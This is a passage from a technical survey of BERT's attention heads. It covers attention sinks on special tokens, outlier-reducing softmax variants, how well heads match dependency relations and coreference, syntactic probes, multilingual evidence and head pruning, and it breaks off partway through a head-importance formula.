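Attention weight is a poor guide to how much special tokens contribute. Kobayashi and colleagues ran pre-trained BERT-base on 992 of Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia segments. Attention was again concentrated on [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation, but these tokens generally contributed little. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so its vectors tend to be shorter where it gets more attention. The correlation was weaker for [CLS] (−0.34) and for full stops and commas (−0.25), and close to zero for other tokens (−0.06).

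Words that are rarer in BERT's training data also tend to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weight is almost unrelated to word frequency. BERT seems to reduce the influence of common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors.

These results show that large attention weights on special tokens add surprisingly little, which favours the no-op reading and counts against a large tag like the one in *Attention Sinks*. They don't rule out a small tag, because later layers could still detect a short vector that always points the same way. The totals for each type of token need careful interpretation, because [SEP] is the attended token in only 1.6% of the pairs and its total would be small even if each [SEP] contributed as much as an ordinary word.

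Length doesn't fully measure influence either, because two long vectors can cancel each other out and the formula covers only one attention step. When we trace words to the prediction, we return to methods that also include the residual connection and later layers.

### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use [SEP] because the softmax gives them no other way to do nothing, changing the softmax should change how the model behaves. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) tried this in *Quantizable Transformers*. They were studying outliers, a few extremely large numbers inside transformers that make it hard to store the models' numbers with only 8 bits each. One huge value stretches the scale so far that ordinary values round to the same few levels.

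In a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI, more than 97% of the outliers in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11 were at [SEP], full stops or commas. The outliers occurred in only a few of the 768 dimensions. The attention head associated with the most affected dimension often gave nearly all its attention to these tokens, whose value vectors were small. It did this for every token in some inputs, while in others it updated certain tokens and barely changed the rest.

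Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the outliers to the difficulty of getting an attention weight close to zero. Suppose that in a text of 128 tokens, the two [SEP] tokens share one score and the other 126 share a lower one. The gap between the scores has to be about 8.7 for those 126 tokens to get only 1% of the attention in total, and about 11 for them to get 0.1%. The softmax would need an infinite gap to produce an exact zero, so training never quite stops pushing the gap wider. Large gaps need vectors with extreme entries. Since layer normalisation rescales every vector, the preceding feed-forward step has to produce huge values for [SEP] to stand out afterwards.

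They pre-trained BERT-base with two alternatives. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big).$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, every weight below about 2.9% becomes exactly zero. In a text of 128 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token 0.8%, so all its weights become zero. The head can therefore output zero without concentrating its attention on special tokens. The other alternative, gated attention, keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output for a token by a learned number between 0 and 1.

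| BERT-base with | Perplexity | Largest value | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| gated attention | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |

(Perplexity measures error in predicting masked words, and lower is better. The largest value is that in an attention layer's output, averaged over the validation texts.)

Clipped softmax and gating both removed most of the outliers in BERT without making predictions worse. A further comparison supports the explanation. When Bondarenko and colleagues stretched only the upper end of the softmax range, which allows exact ones but no exact zeros, the largest value stayed at 741. Gating also worked in OPT, a small text-generating model, but clipped softmax made OPT's predictions worse, and they have no explanation for that.

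The experiment tests what causes the outliers and does not directly test what causes attention to [SEP]. The altered models still had heads that left some tokens nearly unchanged, but they did so without extreme values. Later work confirms that reducing the outliers does not always reduce the attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a change to the residual connections that reduced the largest values by 60%, while the share of attention going to the favoured token rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.2%. By contrast, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate after the attention step reduced both in Pythia-410M.

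Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, attribute the usual link between a token's outliers and the attention it gets to normalising vectors before each step. BERT normalises them afterwards, so we shouldn't use the size of [SEP]'s outliers to infer how much attention it gets.

### Attention sinks in text-generating models

Since 2023, researchers have called tokens like [SEP] attention sinks. Most of this research concerns large models that generate text from left to right, where the sink is usually the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) cite Clark and colleagues' no-op as an earlier description of the same phenomenon.

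The best evidence that the sum-to-1 rule causes sinks comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They trained many small left-to-right models that differed in one respect at a time, and counted the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 30%.

| Attention in the model | Heads with a sink on the first token | Prediction error |
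|---|---|---|
| ordinary softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| softmax with an extra learned key whose value is zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| sigmoid, weights need not sum to 1 | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| sigmoid, weights rescaled to sum to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |

The extra key in the second row is an artificial target for attention, and the sink moved to it completely. When Gu and colleagues replaced its zero value vector with a long one, most of the sinks returned to the first token. This suggests that a good sink has to add very little to the head's output, which fits the short [SEP] value vectors in BERT. The sigmoid scores each token separately, so a head can give low weights to all of them. Sinks almost disappeared with the sigmoid, but they came back when the weights had to sum to 1 again.

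Developers of large models now use similar devices. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Qwen3-Next has gated attention and GPT-OSS has a learned bias that absorbs surplus attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that weakening attention sinks in finished large language models improves performance, but that eliminating them consistently makes it worse.

Barbero and colleagues argue that training favours idle heads because each attention step mixes the tokens' vectors, and too much mixing over many layers would make the vectors all alike. Sinks slow this down. When the team removed the start token from the input of Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" changed the other tokens' vectors much more than it did with the start token present.

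One head in that model closely resembles BERT's direct-object head. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token, which has the shortest value vector.

### How much of this applies to encoders

BERT uses the same softmax, so its idle heads face the same constraint. The short vectors and the effect of clipping were both found in BERT itself, but the experiments with the zero-value key and the sigmoid, and the work on excessive mixing, used only left-to-right models.

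In a left-to-right model, every token can attend to the first one, but the first can attend only to itself. As Gu and colleagues note, its vector therefore doesn't depend on the rest of the text, which makes it a reliable place for heads to put spare attention. BERT attends in both directions, so the [CLS] vector is independent of the rest of the text only when it enters layer 1. After that, both [CLS] and [SEP] can take in content from the words, so it takes measurements like those of Kobayashi and colleagues to show that they contribute little when other tokens attend to them.

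The mixing explanation fits BERT less well. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models of about 120 million parameters trained on texts of 128 tokens, and many more in models trained on longer texts. But Bondarenko and colleagues trained their BERT on texts of at most 128 tokens, and it still developed idle heads and large outliers, so an encoder evidently doesn't need long texts to develop them. The comparison is imperfect because Barbero and colleagues counted only sinks on the first token and would have missed one at the end of the text.

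Among recent models, diffusion language models are the most similar to BERT in this respect. They also use attention in both directions, but they generate text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, found sinks in three of these models. The sinks were often on whitespace, punctuation or mask tokens, and they often moved from step to step. When the researchers blocked attention to the strongest sink in every head, the accuracy of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B on school mathematics problems fell only from 76% to 75%, while that of the left-to-right model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 85% to 2%. With ten sinks blocked, LLaDA-8B fell to 55%.

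BERT may still need [SEP]. Rulli and colleagues suspect that part of the robustness comes from the step-by-step generation, which lets the model postpone tokens whose predictions have become uncertain. A BERT classifier computes its label in one pass, so it cannot postpone anything.

*What are you sinking?* offers a different explanation that does cover encoders. It argues that sinks are fixed reference points that keep a model's vectors consistently oriented, and that BERT has one at each end of the text because it adds a learned vector for every absolute position. Its evidence is mostly the overall pattern of connections in the attention maps. A resting place would produce much the same pattern, so this evidence doesn't distinguish the two explanations. The short vectors don't either, because a reference point should not dominate the output on this account too.

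ModernBERT, an encoder released in 2024, could help to distinguish between these explanations. It encodes relative positions by rotating queries and keys, normalises before each step, and restricts attention in most layers to nearby tokens. If absolute positions cause the two-ended pattern, it should be weaker or absent in ModernBERT. However, there seem to be no published measurements of sinks in this model. *Attention Sink in Transformers* covers more than 200 studies but bases its account of text encoders on BERT and RoBERTa.

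### What it means for the classification token

*JTCSE* (2025), which trains sentence vectors, argues that the heavy attention to [SEP] and final punctuation in deeper layers harms models that rely on [CLS], because [CLS] receives so little attention. Like the study of Java code, it confuses the attention [CLS] receives (its column in the attention map) with the attention [CLS] gives to other tokens (its row). These models would have a problem if [CLS] gave most of its attention to [SEP] in most heads.

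In the last layer of pre-trained BERT, where the [CLS] row has an average entropy of 3.89 nats, this is not the case. In a text of 128 tokens, a row that gives a share $s$ to the two [SEP] has an entropy of at most

$$H_b(s) + s \log 2 + (1-s)\log 126,$$

which falls to 3.89 at $s = 0.39$. On average, then, at least 61% of the last-layer attention of [CLS] goes to tokens other than [SEP]. Some of that may go to punctuation or to [CLS] itself, and the share could be higher or lower after fine-tuning.

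## Comparing heads with grammatical annotation

In head 10 of layer 8 of BERT-base, direct objects attend to their verbs. Researchers measure how regularly a head's attention follows a grammatical relation like this one by comparing it with a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their grammatical relations.

Most of these studies use dependency grammar, which links every word in a sentence except one to exactly one other word, its governor, and labels the link. (Linguists usually call the governor the "head", which could be confused with an attention head here.) In "The critic praised the film in her review", only "praised" has no governor.

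| Word | Governor | Relation | Where the governor is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | critic | determiner | 1 word to the right |
| critic | praised | subject | 1 to the right |
| the | film | determiner | 1 to the right |
| film | praised | direct object | 2 to the left |
| in | praised | preposition | 3 to the left |
| her | review | possessive | 1 to the right |
| review | in | object of a preposition | 2 to the left |

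Clark and colleagues treat each attention head as a predictor that needs no training. For each word, the predicted governor is the other word it attends to most. They ignore [CLS] and [SEP], which they say makes little difference for most heads. For words split into several word pieces, about 8% of their data, they add up the weights going to the pieces and average the weights coming from them. They also test every head in the opposite direction, with the governor attending to the dependent.

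A head could do well on this test without any grammar, because governors tend to be in predictable places. Each relation therefore has a baseline, a rule that always picks the word at the same distance. The best rules for English would get six of the seven links above right. They fail only on "in", where the best rule picks the previous word and would attach "in" to "film", as if the film appeared in her review.

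### Results for BERT-base

The test sentences come from the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank. For each relation, the table gives the most accurate of the 144 heads.

| Relation | Layer and head | Accuracy (%) | Position rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | 8, 11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| direct object | 8, 10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| object of a preposition | 9, 6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| possessive | 7, 6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
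| passive auxiliary ("was sold") | 4, 10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| clause as complement ("said it rose") | 8, 1 | 48.8 | 12.4 |
| subject | 8, 2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| adjective modifier | 4, 10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| preposition | 7, 4 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| noun modifier ("film critic") | 4, 10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| verb particle ("gave up") | 6, 7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| all relations | 7, 6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Accuracy is highest for particles, but this is one of the less interesting results because picking the previous word already gets 91.4%. The determiner, direct-object and preposition-object heads beat their position rules by more than 40 points, while the gain for noun modifiers is 0.2 points. No head is good at grammar in general. The best one finds 34.5% of all governors, compared with 26.3% for always picking the next word. Clark and colleagues conclude that single heads don't capture dependency structure as a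 whole. They also chose some of the relations in their table, including possessives and particles, because heads do well on them.

These accuracies cover only the words that stand in the relation. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, write the same measure as

$$\mathrm{DepAcc} = \frac{|\{(i,j) \in E : j = \arg\max A[i]\}|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ contains all the pairs of words in the relation and $A[i]$ is the attention row of word $i$. Words outside $E$ don't count. A head in which every word attended to the nearest verb on its left would get a high score for direct objects, although it would do the same for adverbs and prepositions.

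Naming a head after one relation can therefore be misleading. Head 10 of layer 4 is the best head for three relations in the table (passive auxiliaries, adjective modifiers and noun modifiers), and in all three the governor usually comes soon after the dependent. Limisiewicz and colleagues found similar heads shared between adjectives, auxiliaries and determiners, and describe them as finding the main word of a phrase. This seems to describe head 10 better than "passive auxiliary head". The head also does more than pick the next word, which would find the governor for only 40.5% of passive auxiliaries.

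Another difficulty is that a head can mark a relation differently from the treebank. In possessives such as "the company's plant", the best head links "'s" to the governor, "plant", whereas the treebank links "company" to it. Clark and colleagues counted "'s" as correct, and the 80.5% includes these cases.

Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, uses this possessive head as an example of near-discrete processing, where a network of continuous numbers behaves almost like a symbolic rule. In a sentence about employees working "at its giant Renton, Walsh, plant", the word "its" attends sharply to "plant", with five tokens in between. Boleda reverses the layer and head numbers, calling it head 7 of layer 6. However, Boleda's definition of near-discrete processing requires a small part of the network to have a causal role in it, which an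 attention map can't establish.

### Larger and fine-tuned models

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) repeated the test on larger models with 384 heads each: BERT-large, two versions of it (one fine-tuned on CoLA and one on MNLI), RoBERTa-large, and a BERT-large with random weights. They used 1,000 English sentences from a different treebank and ignored the direction of each link.

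| Relation | Position rule | BERT-large | After CoLA | After MNLI | RoBERTa-large | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| determiner | 56.7 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 95.3 | 74.4 | 12.6 |
| object | 40.5 | 86.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 69.3 | 12.9 |
| subject | 40.4 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 50.2 | 16.8 |
| adjective modifier | 78.7 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 79.3 | 11.1 |
| adverbial clause | 10.2 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 23.2 | 13.3 |
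| clause as subject | 25.9 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 63.0 | 44.4 | 22.2 |

The pattern resembles that of BERT-base, with large gains for objects and small ones for adjectives. It changes little after fine-tuning, so a sentence classifier probably still has heads of this kind. The table gives the maximum for each model separately, so the best head for a relation may differ after fine-tuning. The version of BERT-large that distinguishes capital letters reaches only 77.4% for objects, so two separately trained BERT models can differ more than one model does before and after fine-tuning.

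Htut and colleagues suggest that training on MNLI, a task about meaning, improves links between distant clauses. The score for clauses as subjects rises from 48.1% to 63.0%, but every score in that row is a multiple of 1/27, so the data probably contain about 27 such clauses, and the rise would amount to four more correct answers. The remaining evidence is a smaller rise for adverbial clauses.

They also looked for a head that represents the grammatical structure of whole sentences. For each head they computed the maximum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words into one tree with the highest total attention. No head produced trees much better than a chain linking each word to the next, even though they supplied the correct root for the heads' trees but not for the chain. RoBERTa scored lowest among the trained models when they used each word's strongest link, but highest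 when the links had to form a tree. Which model's attention seems more grammatical therefore depends on how the links are extracted.

### Choosing the best of 144 heads

Each score above comes from the best head for its relation, and choosing the best head favours lucky results. Suppose all 144 heads had a true accuracy of 50% on a relation that occurs 100 times. Each score would have a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the best of 144 independent scores would average about 63%, or about 2.6 standard errors too high. With 10,000 occurrences, the best score would average only 51.3%. Luck can therefore inflate the scores for rare relations much more than those for common ones such as determiners.

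Htut and colleagues picked the best of the random BERT-large's 384 heads in the same way, and that head reached between 11% and 22%, so the 86% doesn't come only from searching through many heads.

A better remedy is to choose the heads on one set of sentences and test them on another. Limisiewicz and colleagues did this with BERT-base, choosing heads on 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament and testing them on news and Wikipedia. The head chosen for objects scored 84.9%, against 39.2% for the position rule, and the head for determiners scored 95.2%, against 56.5%. For most relations other than clauses, ten annotated sentences were enough to find heads that beat the rule, which would be unlikely if the best heads were only narrowly ahead by chance.

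Another problem with selecting among 144 varied heads is that one may match a relation because it follows a simpler regularity that usually gives the same answer, and more data doesn't solve this. The position rules exclude only regularities based on a fixed distance. These studies don't test a rule such as "pick the nearest verb on the left", which would probably do well on English objects. In the examples from head 10 of layer 8, words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP], which is evidence against the head applying this rule to every word. The examples don't show whether the head distinguishes objects from other nouns that follow a verb.

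### Heads with several roles

Pande and colleagues approached reliability differently, using the statistical test described earlier, which allows a head to have several roles. Testing 144 heads for four roles on four tasks takes 2,304 tests, and at the usual 5% level chance alone could produce around a hundred false positives. The risk is small here because nearly all the p-values were close to 0 or 1, with only 1.8% between 0.05 and 0.95. Another weakness is that the test compares a head with even attention and not with a position rule, so a head that attends to neighbouring words can qualify as syntactic.

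Heads that score high for attending to grammatically related words also tend to score high for attending to nearby words, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85 depending on the task. Subject heads often also attend to the words just after, and object heads to the words just before. One head in the QNLI model had eight of the nine more specific roles that Pande and colleagues distinguished. Heads with several roles are most common in the middle layers, except in the QQP model, where they are most common in earlier layers. The last two layers contain very few syntactic heads on any task. If grammar affects the label through such heads, it must mostly do so before the final step in which [CLS] collects its content.

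Several heads can also each cover part of one relation. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a head in layer 3 that links adjectives to nouns up to two positions away and one in layer 7 that does so over longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". Averaging the attention of up to four heads per relation raised accuracy for subjects from 62.7% to 76.0%. However, they had changed the treebank after looking at BERT's attention, for example by treating "is" rather than "animal" as the root of "cat is an animal". With the original annotation, the 76.0% drops to 70.1%.

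### Coreference and semantic frames

Two expressions are coreferent if they refer to the same thing, like "the critic" and "her" in the example sentence. Clark and colleagues tested whether the main word of a coreferent expression attends most to the main word of an earlier expression that refers to the same thing. They used a standard annotated collection, CoNLL-2012, and cut its documents to 128 tokens.

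| Method | All (%) | Pronouns | Names | Other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nearest other expression | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| nearest with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| head 4 of layer 5 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |

The rule-based system first looks for an identical expression, then for one with the same main word, then for one that agrees in number, gender and person, and finally accepts any other expression. A single head scores within 4 percentage points of this system. A specialised neural system reached 83%, but it was tested on full documents, so the comparison is rough.

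The head does especially well on ordinary nouns, where it beats matching identical words by 18 points. Clark and colleagues suggest that it can also match synonyms, which string matching cannot do. Coreferent expressions are usually further apart than grammatically related words, so adjacency is a less likely explanation here than for subjects. But the test uses only expressions known to have an antecedent, so it doesn't measure what the head does with other expressions.

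There is much less evidence for heads that track meaning in a broader sense. Kovaleva and colleagues used FrameNet, a database that describes situations and the roles in them, such as the buyer, seller and goods in a sale. They selected 473 short sentences in which the word that evokes the situation and the word that fills a role were at least two tokens apart. For each head, they took the largest weight between the annotated words in each sentence and averaged it over all the sentences. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In both heads, for example, "agitated" attends strongly to "he" in the sentence "He was becoming agitated".

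They rightly call this limited evidence. The two averages exceed the 99th percentile for all heads, but the top one or two of 144 heads always will. More importantly, they make no comparison with unrelated words at the same distance, so they do not rule out that the heads favour, for instance, pronouns at the start of short sentences.

### Combining the heads

If different heads specialise in different relations, a combination of them should recover more grammar than any single one. Clark and colleagues tested this with probes, small models that they trained on the treebank while leaving BERT unchanged. The simpler probe uses only attention weights:

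$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\, \alpha_{ij}^k + u_k\, \alpha_{ji}^k\right).$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability that word $i$ governs word $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}^k$ is the attention from $i$ to $j$ in head $k$. The probe learns two numbers per head, $w_k$ and $u_k$, one for each direction of attention, and uses the same values for every pair of words.

The second probe lets these numbers depend on the words. It replaces $w_k$ with $W_k \cdot (v_i \oplus v_j)$, where $v_i \oplus v_j$ joins the two words' vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. It replaces $u_k$ in the same way. This probe can rely mainly on the determiner head for "the" and "cat", and on the object head for "film" and "praised".

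| Method | Correct governors (%) |
|---|---|
| always the next word | 26 |
| small network with word vectors and distances, no attention | 58 |
| probe with attention only | 61 |
| probe with attention and word vectors | 77 |
| the same probe, BERT with random weights | 30 |

The attention-only probe scores 61%, almost twice as much as the best single head, without any information about which words it is linking. It does slightly better than a network that is given the words and the distances between them. So the attention maps together contain a good deal of information about grammar.

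The gap between the two probes' scores, 61 and 77, suggests that this grammar is spread over specialized heads, and that reading it requires knowing which head to use for which words. A word that isn't a determiner still attends to something in the determiner head, and the simpler probe has to give that link the same weight as a real one. The second probe can use word vectors to reduce that weight. The attention map shows a strong link between two words but doesn't label their relation, and much of the information needed to identify it comes from the words themselves.

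Some of the 16 points may instead come from the second probe learning from the treebank which kinds of words usually go together. It has far more parameters for this (576 for each number in a word vector, against the first probe's 288 in total). The random-weights result of 30 doesn't rule this out, because the word vectors in this probe act only by weighting the heads, and an untrained network has few distinctive heads to weight. A trained BERT has reliable previous-word and next-word heads, from which the probe can get distances. With words and distances alone, it could perhaps approach the 58% of the small network. The safest estimate of what BERT's attention adds is therefore the difference between 77 and 58.

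Clark and colleagues also compare the 77% with the 80% of the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. This probe learns a linear transformation of BERT's vectors that makes the distance between two words' vectors approximate the number of links between them in the syntactic tree. According to *Derivational Probing* (2025), it showed that full syntactic trees are implicit in the vectors. Clark and colleagues infer from the similar scores that the vectors don't contain much more grammatical information than the attention maps. These scores don't justify that conclusion, because the structural probe uses a single layer and ignores the direction of links, while the 77% was achieved with the help of word vectors.

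Limisiewicz and colleagues built trees from combinations of heads without training such weights, using annotated sentences only to choose the heads. With one head per relation and direction, 37.4% of the governors were correct, slightly more than the 35.5% for a simple chain. With up to four heads per relation and direction, and 48 heads in all, 52.0% were correct. Only 21.7% of words had both the right governor and the right label.

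### Other languages

English has a fairly fixed word order, which makes grammar and position hard to separate. Kovaleva and colleagues ran into this problem when they found that their candidate heads for verbs and subjects had diagonal attention maps, and they proposed studying languages with other word orders.

Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, tested mBERT, a version of BERT-base trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, on translations of the same sentences in 18 languages. Head 9 of layer 3 linked subjects and verbs in 60% of cases in English and 52% in Hindi. The best rule based only on word position links 39% in English but only 10% in Hindi, where the verb comes last, often several words after the subject. This is the strongest evidence that a subject head tracks more than adjacency.

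Results for whole trees are more mixed. The next table shows the best single head found by Ravishankar and colleagues alongside the combinations of up to four heads that Limisiewicz and colleagues tested on individual relations, both in mBERT. The first pair of columns gives the percentage of correct links in a tree, and the second pair gives the average accuracy for relations other than clauses.

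| Language | Trees: neighbouring words | Trees: best head | Relations: position rule | Relations: combined heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36 | 47 | 52.8 | 73.2 |
| German | 36 | 49 | 42.3 | 72.9 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 50.6 | 72.8 |
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 44.3 | 69.7 |
| Finnish | 42 | 48 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| Indonesian | 47 | 50 | 47.0 | 64.2 |
| Turkish | 52 | 55 | 60.0 | 68.0 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 41.8 | 32.4 |
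| Japanese | 43 | 45 | 56.9 | 69.5 |

Ravishankar and colleagues report that attention beats the baseline in every language, but its lead in French is only one point, and they used the test sentences themselves to choose the best of 144 heads. The combined heads still do well in French, so trees from one head are evidently a poor measure of a model whose heads specialise.

Korean scores highest for trees but lowest for relations, possibly because Limisiewicz and colleagues chose their Korean heads on one treebank and tested them on another. Ravishankar and colleagues left Korean out of a similar comparison because the annotation differed. Limisiewicz and colleagues instead attribute the weaker results for Turkish, Korean and Japanese to mBERT's training data containing less text in those languages.

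Some heads have the same function in several languages. Head 8 of layer 10 produced the best trees in seven of the 18 languages, including English, Czech and Finnish. Heads that identify subjects also overlap between languages, with Japanese as the main exception.

Ravishankar and colleagues then fine-tuned mBERT to predict grammatical links. The best head's score rose from 47% to 71% in English and from 53% to 78% in Czech, but fell slightly in Japanese. They measured these scores on the training sentences, so memorisation may account for some of the gains. In another run, they updated only the matrices that produce value vectors. Attention still matched the grammatical links much more closely, even though attention weights are computed from queries and keys. This can happen because new values in one layer change the vectors from which the next layer computes its queries and keys.

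### Newer encoders and the state of the evidence

Nobody seems to have published a relation-by-relation comparison for the heads of DeBERTa-v3 or ModernBERT. Riaz, Kim and Surdeanu (2026) come closest in *Beyond Sequence Order*. They trained small RoBERTa and ModernBERT models with and without grammatical tags added to the input, then picked 20 sentence pairs that only the tagged model judged correctly. The tagged model had higher attention from verb to object in 90% of cases for RoBERTa and 85% for ModernBERT. These figures average over all the heads in the middle layers, so they don't show whether ModernBERT has an object head. They also don't show that the extra attention produced the right answers, because the sample included no pairs that both models judged correctly.

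*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares the vectors of BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT by applying a structural probe at successive points in each model. Trees are easiest to recover at point 16 of 26, 9 of 13 and 30 of 46 respectively, which is 60% to 70% of the way through each model. The three encoders therefore build up grammatical information at a similar relative depth, although they encode position differently. It is unknown whether they use similar heads to do this.

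Some kinds of grammar may also be processed mainly outside the attention heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) searched large language models for the units that respond most to grammatical contrasts. The units for agreement, as between "she" and "walks", were mainly in the feed-forward steps, while those for links that often span longer distances, such as between "herself" and its antecedent, were mainly in the attention steps. If BERT is similar, a survey of its heads would miss much of what it has learned about agreement.

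*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers published up to July 2025 on grammar in transformer language models. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Most of the papers (69%) test only English. Of 140 papers that examine a model's internal parts, 79% report clear evidence of grammatical knowledge, although Graichen and colleagues warn that positive findings are more likely to be published.

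They also found that probes succeed about equally often for all kinds of grammar, whereas the models themselves judge some kinds, such as agreement, clearly better than others. A successful probe is therefore a poor guide to what a model uses. Yet 81% of the work is purely observational, and only 19% intervenes in a model to see what changes.

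## What happens when heads are removed

In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs, but this doesn't show that BERT needs the head to predict any label. To find out which heads a model needs, researchers disable some and measure how its scores change. They can do this in several ways, which test different things.

### Four ways to disable heads

The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero. The residual connection still carries each token's vector forward, but the head adds nothing to it.

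Another way to remove a head is to make its attention uniform, so that each of the $n$ tokens gets a weight of $1/n$. The head then outputs the average of all the value vectors and no longer selects between tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) still uses this method, in a text-generating model. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) uses a related method for encoders like BERT, replacing the attention maps with constant ones. A constant map can still make every token attend to its neighbour, so this method removes only the part of a head's attention that depends on the input.

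Zeroing a head and making its attention uniform can give opposite results. The table compares both methods on the invented "great film" head and on its idle version, which puts 97% of its attention on [SEP]. The last two columns show how far the output for [CLS] moves.

| Head | Normal output | Change if set to zero | Change if made uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| broad attention | (1.11, 0.79) | 1.36 | 0.41 |
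| idle, attending to [SEP] | (0.13, 0.14) | 0.19 | 1.10 |

Zeroing the idle head has little effect, but making its attention uniform causes it to add content that its original attention excluded. For the head with broad attention, zeroing is a more drastic change than making attention uniform. Many of BERT's heads may resemble the idle head, since [SEP] gets over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10.

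Pruning with retraining removes heads and lets the rest of the model adapt. It tests whether the model can learn to do the task without those heads, not whether the original model used them. Another method keeps a single head and disables the others to test what that head can do alone.

### Pruning a translation model

The best-known evidence that specialised heads matter comes from a translation model, not from BERT. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the model's encoder, which has 6 layers of 8 heads and processes an English sentence. A second network, the decoder, uses the final vectors of all the words to generate the Russian, German or French translation. Unlike a BERT sentence classifier, the model has no classification token and does not predict a label.

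They defined three roles for heads:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same neighbouring position, either the previous or the next token, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head finds the other word in a grammatical relation with an accuracy at least 10% higher than that of the best position rule. They tested subjects, objects, adjectives and adverbs.
- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

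Each model had one rare-word head, in the first layer. In the model trained on film subtitles, this head attended most to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common tokens. A method that traces the predicted word's score back through the network rated this head as by far the most important in its layer. It also tended to rate positional heads highly.

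To see which heads the model could do without, Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty for open gates:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{h} \big(1 - P(g_i = 0)\big).$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each. The actual count changes in whole steps, which gives training no gradient to follow, so the method draws each gate at random from a distribution that training can adjust. Like clipped softmax, it stretches the values slightly and cuts them off at 0 and 1, so that a gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost certain to be open or almost certain to be closed.

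Most heads could be removed with little loss in translation quality. With 10 of the 48 encoder heads left, English–Russian translation lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score. When 17 heads remained, they still covered all of the roles.

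This is good evidence that the roles are useful for translation, but weaker evidence about the original heads, because the encoder kept learning while the gates closed. When few heads were left, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that after enough retraining, the surviving heads may no longer correspond to the heads they started as.

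Models trained from scratch with the same small set of heads translated worse than the pruned models. With 26 heads in the whole model, for example, the pruned version scored 28.90 and the version trained from scratch scored 28.41. Extra heads apparently help a model learn, even if the finished model works without them.

### How many heads BERT can lose

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a three-way entailment task, and then removed heads by setting them to zero, without retraining the model. Removing any one head usually changed accuracy very little, and sometimes raised it.

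They next kept only the best head in one layer at a time and left the other eleven layers intact. The largest loss was 0.96 percentage points, in layer 9, and none of the losses was statistically significant. The result also held when they chose the best head on separate data.

To remove heads from all layers at once, they needed a quick way to rank them. They multiplied each head's output by a number $\xi_h$, which is 1 normally and 0 when the head is gone, and defined the importance of head $h$ as

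$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right| .$$

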